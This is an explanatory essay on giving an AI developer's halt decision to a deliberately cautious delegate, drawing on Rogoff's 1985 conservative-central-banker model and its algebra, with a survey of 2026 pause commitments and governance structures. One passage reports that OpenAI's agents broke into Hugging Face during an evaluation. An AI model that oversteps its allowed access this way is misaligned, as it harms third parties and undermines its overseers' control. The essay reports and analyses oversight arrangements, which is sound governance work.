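# Appointing a deliberately cautious decision-maker to hold an AI developer's halt decision

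## Promises to halt AI development and who now decides

A halt decision is the decision to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of an AI model because of its risks. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published policies on dangerous capabilities. Some have also made a pause commitment, a promise to halt if stated danger conditions arise. These promises are voluntary, and at most of the companies the executives who made them also judge whether the conditions have arisen. Those executives are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mainly in connection with inflation, and one of their remedies is to give the decision to someone else.

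### What a halt can cover

A developer can halt at any of several stages in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's safeguards into three stages: research, when the company keeps models in sealed test environments; internal deployment, when it uses them itself; and external deployment, when customers get them.

Halting only the last stage leaves some of the danger in place. According to Exame (2026), Anthropic told the news site Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove its risks. OpenAI experienced this directly in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited that incident alongside early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might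 reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

The halts of late 2026 were all partial. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pre-training (the long first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI paused some internal training and postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Exame reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general suspension.

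### Why a promise to halt is hard to keep

Suppose a developer has promised to halt under certain dangerous conditions, and those conditions arise while a rival is three months behind. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of the lead. A three-month lead is roughly realistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the leading American developers as often only a few months apart in the essay Mathur reported on, and he put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Customers who want the better model can also go elsewhere during the delay. OpenAI described its own pauses in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

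The halt lowers the chance of catastrophe, which mostly benefits people outside the company. But if the rival carries on, the catastrophe may happen anyway.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general form of this difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper on economic policy. The problem, called time inconsistency, is that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a teacher announces an exam so that her students will study. By the morning of the exam they have studied, and holding it would only leave her with papers to set and mark, so her best choice is to cancel.

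The teacher has learned nothing new and wants what she wanted before. Her reasons changed because the promise helped her early, while the burden of keeping it came later. The students can also foresee this, and if they expect her to cancel, they won't study and the announcement will fail from the start.

A pause commitment has a similar shape from the developer's point of view. The promise attracts safety-minded recruits, reassures officials and may lead rivals to make promises of their own, and all of this happens while the danger is still distant. The bill arrives later, when a valuable model is sitting in the laboratory. (The fit is imperfect. An exam has no further use once the students have studied, whereas the danger that a halt guards against is still there when the halt falls due.)

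Credibility is the degree to which others expect a promise to be kept, and flexibility is the ability to depart from the usual response when circumstances justify it. Kydland and Prescott favored fixed rules, which gain credibility by giving up flexibility. That trade-off is difficult for an AI developer because nobody can yet specify in advance exactly which test results should stop a training run.

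### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

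Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) the company separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the industry recommendations on its own. A much narrower pause commitment survives in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic promises there to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

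- It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

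"Highly capable" meant, in February, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

Neither situation covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where a developer would lose the most by halting and a promise would be most useful to outsiders. Anthropic did keep the option of halting in such a race. Since a revision in April, the company has stated explicitly that it may also pause outside those two situations, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, it promises to "strongly consider" doing so. That wording keeps the company's options open but gives outsiders very little reason to believe it would pause.

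Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models, and the world could end up less safe. The company added in the same document that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

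Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons when it announced the new version. First, capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had judged its own top standard for protecting a model against theft "currently not possible".

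Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a company executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member contrasted the new approach with tying oneself to the mast. Ulysses had his crew bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the story is the standard image for a commitment made against one's own later wishes. The board member was therefore describing a choice of flexibility over credibility.

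Critics replied that the promise had been valuable because it did not depend on rivals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled conversations with Anthropic employees, none of whom had described the policy as conditional on other companies adopting something similar. They had said that the company would revise the policy as it learned more, which the commenter considered drastically different. If Anthropic had meant to make a conditional promise, it could have written one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) treated the matter as one of trust. He noted that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes inside Anthropic and regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake, was not at the company when it made those commitments.

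This could be a case of time inconsistency, or Anthropic may simply have learned that its first policy was a poor one. Some of the reasons look like learning. The ambiguity of the tests seems to have surprised the people running them, and no one in 2023 could be sure how politics would go. Competition looks less like learning, because Anthropic says it already recognised when it wrote the first policy that one company would probably struggle to meet the later requirements alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then.

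The timing also fits Kydland and Prescott's pattern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, so that benefit came early. Anthropic met the third safety level in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that would have been expensive. A company learning in good faith could have done the same things in the same order, and I see no way for an outsider to tell whether that is what happened. That uncertainty makes Anthropic's promises less credible, whatever its motives were.

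OpenAI, a competitor with its own reasons to make the collective action argument, has supported it. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. But Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would apply, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

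Anthropic still made costly choices after dropping the pledge. When the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints against the company, Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying a model called Mythos and strictly filtering biological content. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, accepted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices had come at substantial cost, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. Amodei also maintains that the January training delay was a precaution and that no incident prompted it.

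These halts were real and count against the view that executives will always press on, but the executives chose their timing and length. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Anyone relying on that assurance has to trust Anthropic's judgement of its own beliefs when it would have the most to lose by changing them.

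### Who holds the decision

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decisions on development and deployment plans. They then inform the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company needs explicit approval from both bodies only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible here because a company in a close race would use this argument first.

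The table gives the corresponding arrangement at six developers. Anthropic's row follows the July 2026 text. The other rows follow the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Those five rows may be out of date by late 2026, so anyone relying on them should check the current texts. OpenAI, for example, was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

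| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person he designates, on advice from an internal safety group; the board, which oversees safety through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, may reverse the decision | 2025 |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve when marginal risk plays a major role | July 2026 |
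| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | 2025 |
| Meta | A leadership team, after review by research and product staff | 2025 |
| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | 2025 |
| xAI | "Risk owners" answer for particular dangers; the final decision is not clearly assigned | 2025 |

In at least four of the six rows the decision rests with executives. Boards appear, where they appear at all, as a second look.

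A political agreement has since given boards a somewhat larger role. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories commit to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, and an outside auditor or evaluator. Each company is also to designate an independent board committee to oversee the process, receive the internal and external reviewers' reports, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

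The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Fixing a problem might in practice mean stopping a training run, but as described by IANS and Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the board provisions include no express power to halt. Each company picks its own committee, and the published descriptions include no standard for how cautious members should be and no protection for members whose caution becomes inconvenient.

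One proposal borrows from Rogoff's 1985 case for a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Whoever chooses the holder of the halt decision (the appointer) would give it to a delegate, a person or committee more averse to the harm than the appointer is. The delegate will sometimes halt a model that hindsight shows to have been safe, and the appointer accepts those needless halts in advance in exchange for a promise that others can believe.

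## Rogoff's 1985 case for a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

A central bank's promise of low inflation is a standard case of time inconsistency. Unexpected inflation temporarily raises output and employment, so once people have planned around stable prices, a little extra inflation looks attractive. Kydland and Prescott proposed a fixed rule. Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, instead proposed changing who sets policy. He found that society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation relative to employment. He called such a banker conservative, in a sense unrelated to party politics.

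He also found that the ideal banker's weight on inflation is "large, but finite". Rogoff (1983) circulated an earlier version of the paper at the Federal Reserve, and its subtitle described the tradeoff as "Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs".

Most of the algebra is school level. The derivation below uses output where Rogoff used employment, and otherwise stays close to the simplified model in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1998).

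### The model

Events follow a fixed order. Workers and firms sign wage contracts, based on the inflation they expect. Then something unforeseen happens, such as a bad harvest or a jump in the price of oil. The central bank sees it and chooses the inflation rate. (Real central banks control inflation only loosely, but the simplification does no harm here.)

Output depends on how far inflation departs from what people expected:

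y = ȳ + (π − πᵉ) + ε

Here y is output, ȳ its normal level, π inflation and πᵉ expected inflation. If prices rise faster than wage contracts allowed for, labour is cheaper than expected, so firms hire more people and output rises. The last term, ε, is an unforeseen event that economists call a supply shock. It is zero on average, and its variance σ² (the average of its square) measures how large the shocks tend to be.

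Society dislikes inflation and also dislikes output that falls short of what it wants. Its loss is

½[λ(y − ȳ − k)² + π²]

and smaller is better. The letter λ stands for the weight that society puts on output relative to inflation. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones. The ½ only keeps the later formulas tidy.

The letter k stands for the extra output that policymakers want above the normal level, and the problem would not exist without it. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, explained why a sensible policymaker might want this extra output. Income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work and produce less than would be efficient, and a government that has to pay for its spending cannot remove all of those distortions. The policymaker in this model therefore wants exactly what the public wants.

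### Barro and Gordon's inflation bias

By the time the central bank acts, the wage contracts have fixed πᵉ. Putting the output equation into the loss leaves an expression in which the bank controls only π:

½[λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k)² + π²]

Multiplied out, the bracket contains (1 + λ)π² − 2λ(πᵉ + k − ε)π, plus terms that the bank cannot affect. Any expression of the form aπ² − 2bπ, with a positive, is lowest at π = b/a. The bank therefore chooses

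π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ)

Suppose λ and k both equal 1, there is no shock, and the public expects zero inflation. The bank then picks inflation of 0.5, which raises output by 0.5, and society's loss is 0.25. If the bank had kept inflation at zero as promised, the loss would have been 0.5. The surprise makes people better off, so even a bank with good intentions is tempted to break its promise.

But people can work this out too. If they expect 0.5, the bank's best choice is 0.75, and if they expect 0.75 it is 0.875. Their forecast and the bank's choice agree only when both equal 1. For other values of λ and k, set π equal to πᵉ and let the shock take its average value of zero:

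πᵉ(1 + λ) = λ(πᵉ + k), so πᵉ = λk

Average inflation is λk, which economists call the inflation bias. Average output is only ȳ, because people correctly anticipate inflation on average. Barro and Gordon reached the same result using unemployment instead of output. A central bank that is free to choose inflation each year produces too much of it, without a lasting reduction in unemployment.

With λ and k at 1 and no shocks, society's loss in this equilibrium is 1.0, twice what it would be if the bank could bind itself to keep its promise. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014), a set of teaching notes, ranks the outcomes in the same order, with fooling the public best, a promise that people believe and the bank keeps second, and the equilibrium in which nobody is fooled worst.

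The bank cannot solve this problem just by choosing zero inflation. If the public expects inflation of 1 and the bank delivers zero, firms pay wages that assumed higher prices, and output falls to 1 below normal. Society's loss that year is 2.0, double what it would have been had the bank inflated as expected. Barro and Gordon likened advising such a policymaker to keep prices stable to advising firms to produce more from the same inputs.

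They also pointed out that the argument does not depend on this link between inflation and jobs. It holds whenever a government would benefit from surprising people and people can foresee the temptation. Unexpected inflation, for example, shrinks the real value of government debt, so it works like a tax that nobody had time to avoid. A government short of money would be tempted to use it even if it did nothing for employment.

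Reputation can partly solve this problem. A policymaker who faces the same public year after year may resist creating surprise inflation, knowing that one surprise would raise expected inflation afterwards. Barro and Gordon (1983) built an example of this in a second paper that year, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. The outcome in their example lies between the ideal rule and full discretion, and is closer to discretion when the policymaker cares little about the future.

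In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, presented in December 1986, Rogoff considered reputation elegant but fragile. The same model usually allows many outcomes, including one in which no reputation develops, and it gives the public no basis for knowing which to expect. He suggested that a very patient central banker could help, and that long terms of office might encourage patience.

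### Why not write a rule?

The ideal arrangement in this model is a binding rule that keeps average inflation at zero but still lets inflation respond to shocks. The rule would allow some inflation after a bad harvest, to soften the fall in output, and require prices to fall a little after a good one. The formula is π = −λε/(1 + λ), which is the bank's own response to shocks without the inflation bias.

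Such a rule is hard to write into law. Rogoff doubted that its designers could imagine every kind of shock, let alone work out the right response to shocks that nobody had experienced. A vaguely worded exception for emergencies invites abuse. A long, detailed list of exceptions makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the bank is complying, particularly if only the government has the information.

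A simple rule, such as zero inflation whatever happens, avoids those difficulties by giving up all flexibility. In Barro and Gordon's basic model, this loses nothing, because the policymaker acts on the same information as the public and so cannot cushion the economy against a surprise. Rogoff's central bank acts after the shock, while wages are still fixed, so it can cushion the economy somewhat. Rogoff asked how much of that cushioning society should give up to lower inflation.

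### Handing the choice to a delegate

Suppose the government gives control of inflation to a delegate whose weight on output is λ', smaller than society's λ. The delegate faces the same temptation as before but feels it less. The algebra is unchanged apart from the weight, and it gives

π = λ'k − λ'ε/(1 + λ')

y = ȳ + ε/(1 + λ')

Average inflation falls from λk to λ'k without the delegate having to make speeches or promises. People know who will be choosing inflation, so they expect less of it and settle for smaller wage rises. The delegate then has no reason to create more inflation than they expected.

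The drawback appears in the second equation. With λ' = 1, a shock of −1 lowers output by 0.5, because the bank lets inflation absorb the rest. With λ' = 0.31, the same shock lowers output by 0.76, and with a delegate who gives output no weight, it lowers output by the full 1. Average output stays at ȳ in every case, but output varies more as λ' falls, and bad years bring unemployment that a less strict central banker would have prevented.

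### How conservative the best delegate is

The government should judge each candidate by society's loss, using λ, even though the delegate will act on λ'. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to inflation and output, this gives society's expected loss:

½[λk² + k²λ'² + σ²(λ + λ'²)/(1 + λ')²]

The term λk² is the loss from never getting the extra output, and no central banker can remove it. The term k²λ'² is the loss from the inflation bias. The rest is the loss from shocks, divided between unstable prices and unstable output.

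Making the delegate slightly more conservative reduces the loss from inflation bias while adding very little to the loss from shocks. With λ, k and σ² all equal to 1, moving from λ' = 1 to λ' = 0.9 reduces the loss from the bias by 0.095 and raises the loss from shocks by less than 0.001. A delegate who shares society's preferences already responds to shocks in the way society likes best, so a slight departure does very little damage. The inflation bias is large at that point, so reducing it brings a substantial benefit.

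The trade-off reverses near λ' = 0. Moving from λ' = 0.1 to λ' = 0 reduces the loss from the bias by only 0.005, because hardly any bias is left, but increases the loss from shocks by about 0.083. Removing the last of the inflation bias is therefore not worth losing the remaining flexibility to respond to shocks.

The best delegate lies where the two effects balance. (This step needs a little calculus: differentiate the expected loss with respect to λ' and set the result to zero.) The condition is

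k²λ' = σ²(λ − λ')/(1 + λ')³

The left side is the gain from making the delegate slightly more conservative, and the right side is what society loses through weaker stabilisation. If λ' equals λ, the right side is zero and the left side is positive, so society always gains from some extra conservatism. If λ' is zero, only the right side is positive, so the delegate is too conservative. The best value must therefore lie between zero and λ. This is Rogoff's result that the weight on inflation should be large but finite. He proved it with an envelope theorem, which generalises the argument that small departures from an optimum do very little harm.

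The condition does not give a simple formula for λ'. Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff (1985) model*, solved it exactly with a classical method for fourth-degree equations. For specific numbers, trial and error on a calculator is quicker.

### A worked example

The table compares five arrangements, with λ and k both set to 1. The columns for average inflation and the variance of output assume σ² = 1. The last two columns give society's loss when σ² = 1 and when shocks are larger, with σ² = 4.

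| Who or what sets inflation | Average inflation | Variance of output | Loss, σ² = 1 | Loss, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central banker with society's preferences (λ' = 1) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| A mildly conservative delegate (λ' = 0.53) | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
| A more conservative delegate (λ' = 0.31) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.83 |
| A delegate who ignores output (λ' = 0) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
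| A perfectly binding rule | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

When σ² = 1, the best delegate has λ' of about 0.31, and so weighs inflation relative to output about 3.2 times as heavily as society does. Appointing this delegate reduces society's loss from 1.25 to about 0.87. A perfectly binding rule would reduce it to 0.75, so the delegate recovers roughly three-quarters of what society loses by being unable to commit. A delegate who ignores output would leave a loss of 1.00, which is worse than with the best delegate but still better than not delegating.

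With σ² = 4 the best λ' rises to about 0.53, so the ideal delegate is milder and recovers only a little over half of the avoidable loss. Appointing someone who ignores output now gives society a loss of 2.5, compared with 2.0 if it had kept the decision. In general, appointing such a person is better than not delegating only if σ² is less than (1 + λ)k², which is 2 in this example.

Rogoff illustrated the danger with a country that has to prepare for war and needs to inflate away part of its debt. A central banker who cares only about inflation would refuse to help, and the refusal would be predictable because the government chose that person for this trait.

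The table shows that an appointer can misjudge the shocks without adding much to the loss. Someone who expects σ² = 1 and picks the delegate with λ' of 0.31 will have a loss of 1.83 if σ² turns out to be 4, only 0.10 more than the 1.73 under the ideal choice. Picking the delegate who ignores output would add much more to the loss in the same circumstances, so an appointer who is unsure how large the shocks will be has good reason to avoid that extreme.

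The stronger the temptation, the more conservative the delegate should be. If k doubles to 2 while λ and σ² stay at 1, the best λ' drops from about 0.31 to about 0.14. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts found the same pattern using the natural rate of unemployment in place of k, and they confirmed that the banker should be less conservative when shocks are larger. In their theory, the ideal degree of conservatism also depended on society's preferences and on how strongly inflation and jobs are linked. Of these four factors, only the last was statistically significant in data from industrial countries, so the advice about shocks rests mainly on the logic of the model.

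### What Rogoff assumed

The model is very simple, but the inflation bias also appears in a fuller one. Forty years later, Rogoff and three co-authors returned to the question in *Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, 2025). They noted that most of this literature relied on static models or on approximations that hide how inflation develops over time, and they built a model in which only some firms can change their prices in any given period. Society still did much worse when the central bank could not commit than it did under a binding inflation target.

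That is evidence for the problem more than for Rogoff's remedy. The central bank in the 2025 model shares society's preferences, and the model's economy has no random shocks apart from one-off permanent changes, so the paper does not measure how much harm a conservative delegate would do by being less flexible.

The remedy itself depends on three further assumptions.

**The public knows the delegate's preferences.** Suppose the government appoints a central banker with λ' of 0.31, but the public thinks λ' is equally likely to be 0.31 or 1. With k = 1 and no shock, people expect inflation of about 0.58. The delegate delivers about 0.37, so output ends up about 0.2 below normal. The public's doubt causes this small recession even though the appointee really is conservative.

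The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. In his 1986 paper, Rogoff replied that certainty isn't necessary. A government can choose from a group of people who are likely to be conservative, and the public can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. This seems right, but the expected benefit is smaller when the public is unsure, and the central banker may have to go through an unpopular period of low output before the public is convinced.

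Nobody in the model can dismiss or overrule the central banker before the decision takes effect. The appointer will want to, because once people have signed contracts that assume inflation of 0.31, a government with society's preferences would prefer about 0.65. Rogoff described a Congress that sincerely complains about high interest rates yet reappoints the central banker because reappointment keeps next year's inflation expectations low.

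If people expected Congress to act on its complaints, they would ignore the appointment and expect inflation of 1 again. Rogoff did not think the protection had to last forever, since unexpected inflation works only until people can revise their contracts. A charter that the legislature can repeal may therefore be enough if repeal takes a long time.

Rogoff took seriously a more radical criticism, that a central bank has no real independence because the government will overrule it at once whenever they truly disagree. He replied that committee hearings and debates slow a legislature down, but conceded that this happens only if someone wants the delay, such as creditors whom inflation would hurt. If every legislator wanted to reverse the bank's decision, none would stall. He acknowledged that economists did not yet have a satisfactory theory of why such delegation holds. Later economists replaced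 the bank's complete protection with overrides and contracts.

A strict delegate changes policy less if they are only partly independent. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts modelled this by letting policy follow a weighted average of the delegate's preferences and society's. In the example with σ² = 1, a delegate with half the say would need to weigh inflation about 5.5 times as heavily as society does, instead of the 3.2 times needed with full independence, to produce the same policy. In the model, a government can therefore make up for limited independence by appointing someone stricter, as long as the delegate has some say.

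**The public forms its expectations before the delegate acts, and takes the appointment into account.** The whole benefit in Rogoff's model comes from the resulting fall in expected inflation. If people kept expecting inflation of 1 whoever was in charge, a delegate with λ' of 0.31 would choose inflation of about 0.47 (with λ = k = 1 and no shocks), and output would fall to about 0.53 below normal. Society's loss would be 1.28, compared with 1.0 under a central banker who shared its preferences. If an appointment cannot change what anyone expects, the best central banker in this model is one who dislikes inflation as much as society does.

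## Override clauses, contracts and the power to dismiss

In Rogoff's model, the delegate does the most harm after a large shock, and the government has no way to step in. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed adding an override, a rule that lets the appointer set aside the delegate's decision at some loss to itself. Other economists looked for ways to remove the inflation bias without a conservative delegate. But a government can undo any of these arrangements, and the temptation to inflate gives it a reason to do so.

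### An override at a fixed cost

*Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) summarises Lohmann's proposal. A conservative central bank is independent in normal times, but after a large shock the government threatens to override it unless it helps to stabilise output. Overriding the bank carries a fixed penalty for the government, which might be a damaging public quarrel or a slow vote in the legislature.

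In the model from the previous section, let g be the inflation rate that the government would choose at that moment. If the delegate chooses π instead, the government's loss is higher by ½(1 + λ)(π − g)². If overriding the delegate adds c to the government's loss, the government will override only when the extra loss from π is greater than c, so it tolerates any inflation rate within √(2c/(1 + λ)) of g.

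The delegate knows this, so they choose their own preferred rate if it lies within the government's tolerance and otherwise move just far enough to reach the edge. Moving further would concede more than they need to, and stopping short would provoke an override and bring inflation of g, which they like even less. The threat therefore changes the delegate's choice, but the government never has to carry it out or bear the loss from overriding.

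For example, let λ and k equal 1, the delegate's λ' equal 0.31, and the cost of an override equal 0.25, so that the government tolerates a gap of 0.5. The shock is zero in three years out of four and otherwise −2 or +2 with equal probability, so its variance is still 1.

| Shock | Rate the delegate prefers | Rate the government prefers | Rate the delegate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
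| −2 | 0.80 | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| +2 | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.15 |

After the bad shock, output falls to 1.19 below normal, whereas it would have fallen by 1.53 under the same delegate without an override. The delegate concedes nothing after the good shock, because the two sides then disagree much less.

The override lowers society's expected loss only slightly here, from 0.87 to 0.85, because this delegate was already close to ideal. If the government has instead appointed someone too strict, such as a delegate who ignores output, the same override lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.86.

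The penalty for overriding the delegate must not be too low. If it were 0.04 instead of 0.25, the delegate would have to give way in ordinary years too. People would foresee this, and average inflation would rise from 0.37 to about 0.67.

Lohmann showed that a government able to choose both the delegate's preferences and the cost of an override does better than it would with a fully independent banker, whether that banker shares society's preferences or is more conservative. Mihov and Sibert considered that degree of control implausible. They also pointed out that people must believe the government would intervene in a real emergency and otherwise hold back.

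New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and Britain's Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". As Mihov and Sibert noted, nobody can define such circumstances precisely, so an opportunistic government may claim they exist whenever it wants lower interest rates. In Lohmann's model, the fixed penalty for overriding the central bank discourages this. A legal clause that makes an override look routine might reduce that penalty.

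### Penalties and lower targets

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed changing the central banker's incentives instead of looking for someone with unusual preferences. Suppose that the banker shares society's preferences but also pays a penalty of t for every point of inflation. The banker then chooses

π = [λ(πᵉ + k − ε) − t]/(1 + λ)

and people expect inflation of λk − t. If the government sets t equal to λk, expected inflation is zero and the banker's choice becomes π = −λε/(1 + λ). This is exactly the ideal rule from the previous section, the one that Rogoff thought too complicated to write into law. With λ, k and σ² all equal to 1, society's loss is 0.75, compared with 0.87 under the best conservative delegate.

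The result depends on the penalty being proportional to inflation. Each extra point of inflation adds the same amount to the penalty, so the penalty lowers inflation equally in every year without changing the banker's response to shocks. A penalty that grew with the square of inflation would discourage inflation most after a bad harvest, when some inflation is useful. Rogoff's delegate behaves like a banker who has society's preferences and faces a squared penalty of ½(λ/λ' − 1)π².

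Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, suggest that instead of a fine, the penalty could be a smaller chance of a bonus or reappointment, or a loss of reputation after outside experts publicly criticise the bank's record. New Zealand's arrangement was the closest to a performance contract of those that Walsh (1995) compared in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*. It had set procedures for choosing targets and holding the bank accountable, but Walsh added that nobody had yet really tested it.

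The government also has to know how large a penalty to impose, and sometimes whether to penalise or reward inflation. Persson and Tabellini extended the model to economies in which interest rates sometimes fall to zero and cannot go lower. When rates are at zero, higher expected inflation would help revive demand, so if rates reach zero often enough, the best contract rewards inflation. They would also hold the central bank responsible for inflation only when it has the means to control it.

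An inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's penalty. In Svensson (1995), *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the government sets the target below the inflation rate it wants, by the amount of the bias. If society's best rate is 2% and the bias is 1 percentage point, the government announces a target of 1%. The central bank still overshoots its target by the amount of the bias, so inflation averages 2%. The algebra is the same as Walsh's, because lowering the target adds a term proportional to inflation to the bank's loss.

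Svensson called a central bank with an inflation target below society's preferred rate "inflation-target conservative". Rogoff's "weight-conservative" delegate aims for the same rate as society but dislikes inflation more strongly. In the basic model, the lower target is better than Rogoff's approach because it does not make output more variable. Svensson thought targets were much easier to put into practice than contracts, though he accepted that inflation might exceed them on average and that people might not fully believe them.

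Targets are also hard to monitor. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, noted that monetary policy takes perhaps 18 months to two years to affect inflation, and by then other things have affected it too. A central bank that misses its target can therefore blame events outside its control. He proposed that outsiders judge the bank by its published inflation forecast, which they can see when the bank makes its decision.

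Both methods work less well if the government is unsure what its banker wants. A target influences bankers only as far as they care about missing it, whereas a penalty has a fixed size. Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, found that the best proportional penalty therefore does better than the best target, and that combining them does better still. The Bank of England's *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* also ranked the penalty above the target. Neither method removes the extra instability from not knowing how the banker will respond to shocks.

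### When a conservative delegate is still worth having

If a contract or a target can remove the whole bias without any drawback, Rogoff's delegate seems unnecessary. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood found that a conservative delegate becomes useful again if wage-setters know something about a shock before they sign wage contracts and the government cannot adjust the terms of the delegation to remove the resulting variation in the bias.

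Suppose everyone expects a bad harvest to lower output by 1. Output then falls further short of the government's target, and with λ = k = 1 the inflation bias rises from 1 to 2. If everyone instead expects an equally good harvest, the bias falls to 0. Walsh's penalty of 1 offsets the bias on average, but it leaves inflation at 1 in the bad year and −1 in the good year. Because people expect both, neither changes output.

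A delegate with a λ' of 0.5, facing a penalty of 0.5, would produce inflation of only 0.5 and −0.5 in those years. The drawback Rogoff identified is that the delegate stabilizes output less, so an unforeseen shock of −1 now lowers output by 0.67 instead of 0.5. The government should accept some of this extra instability if the foreseeable swings in the bias are large.

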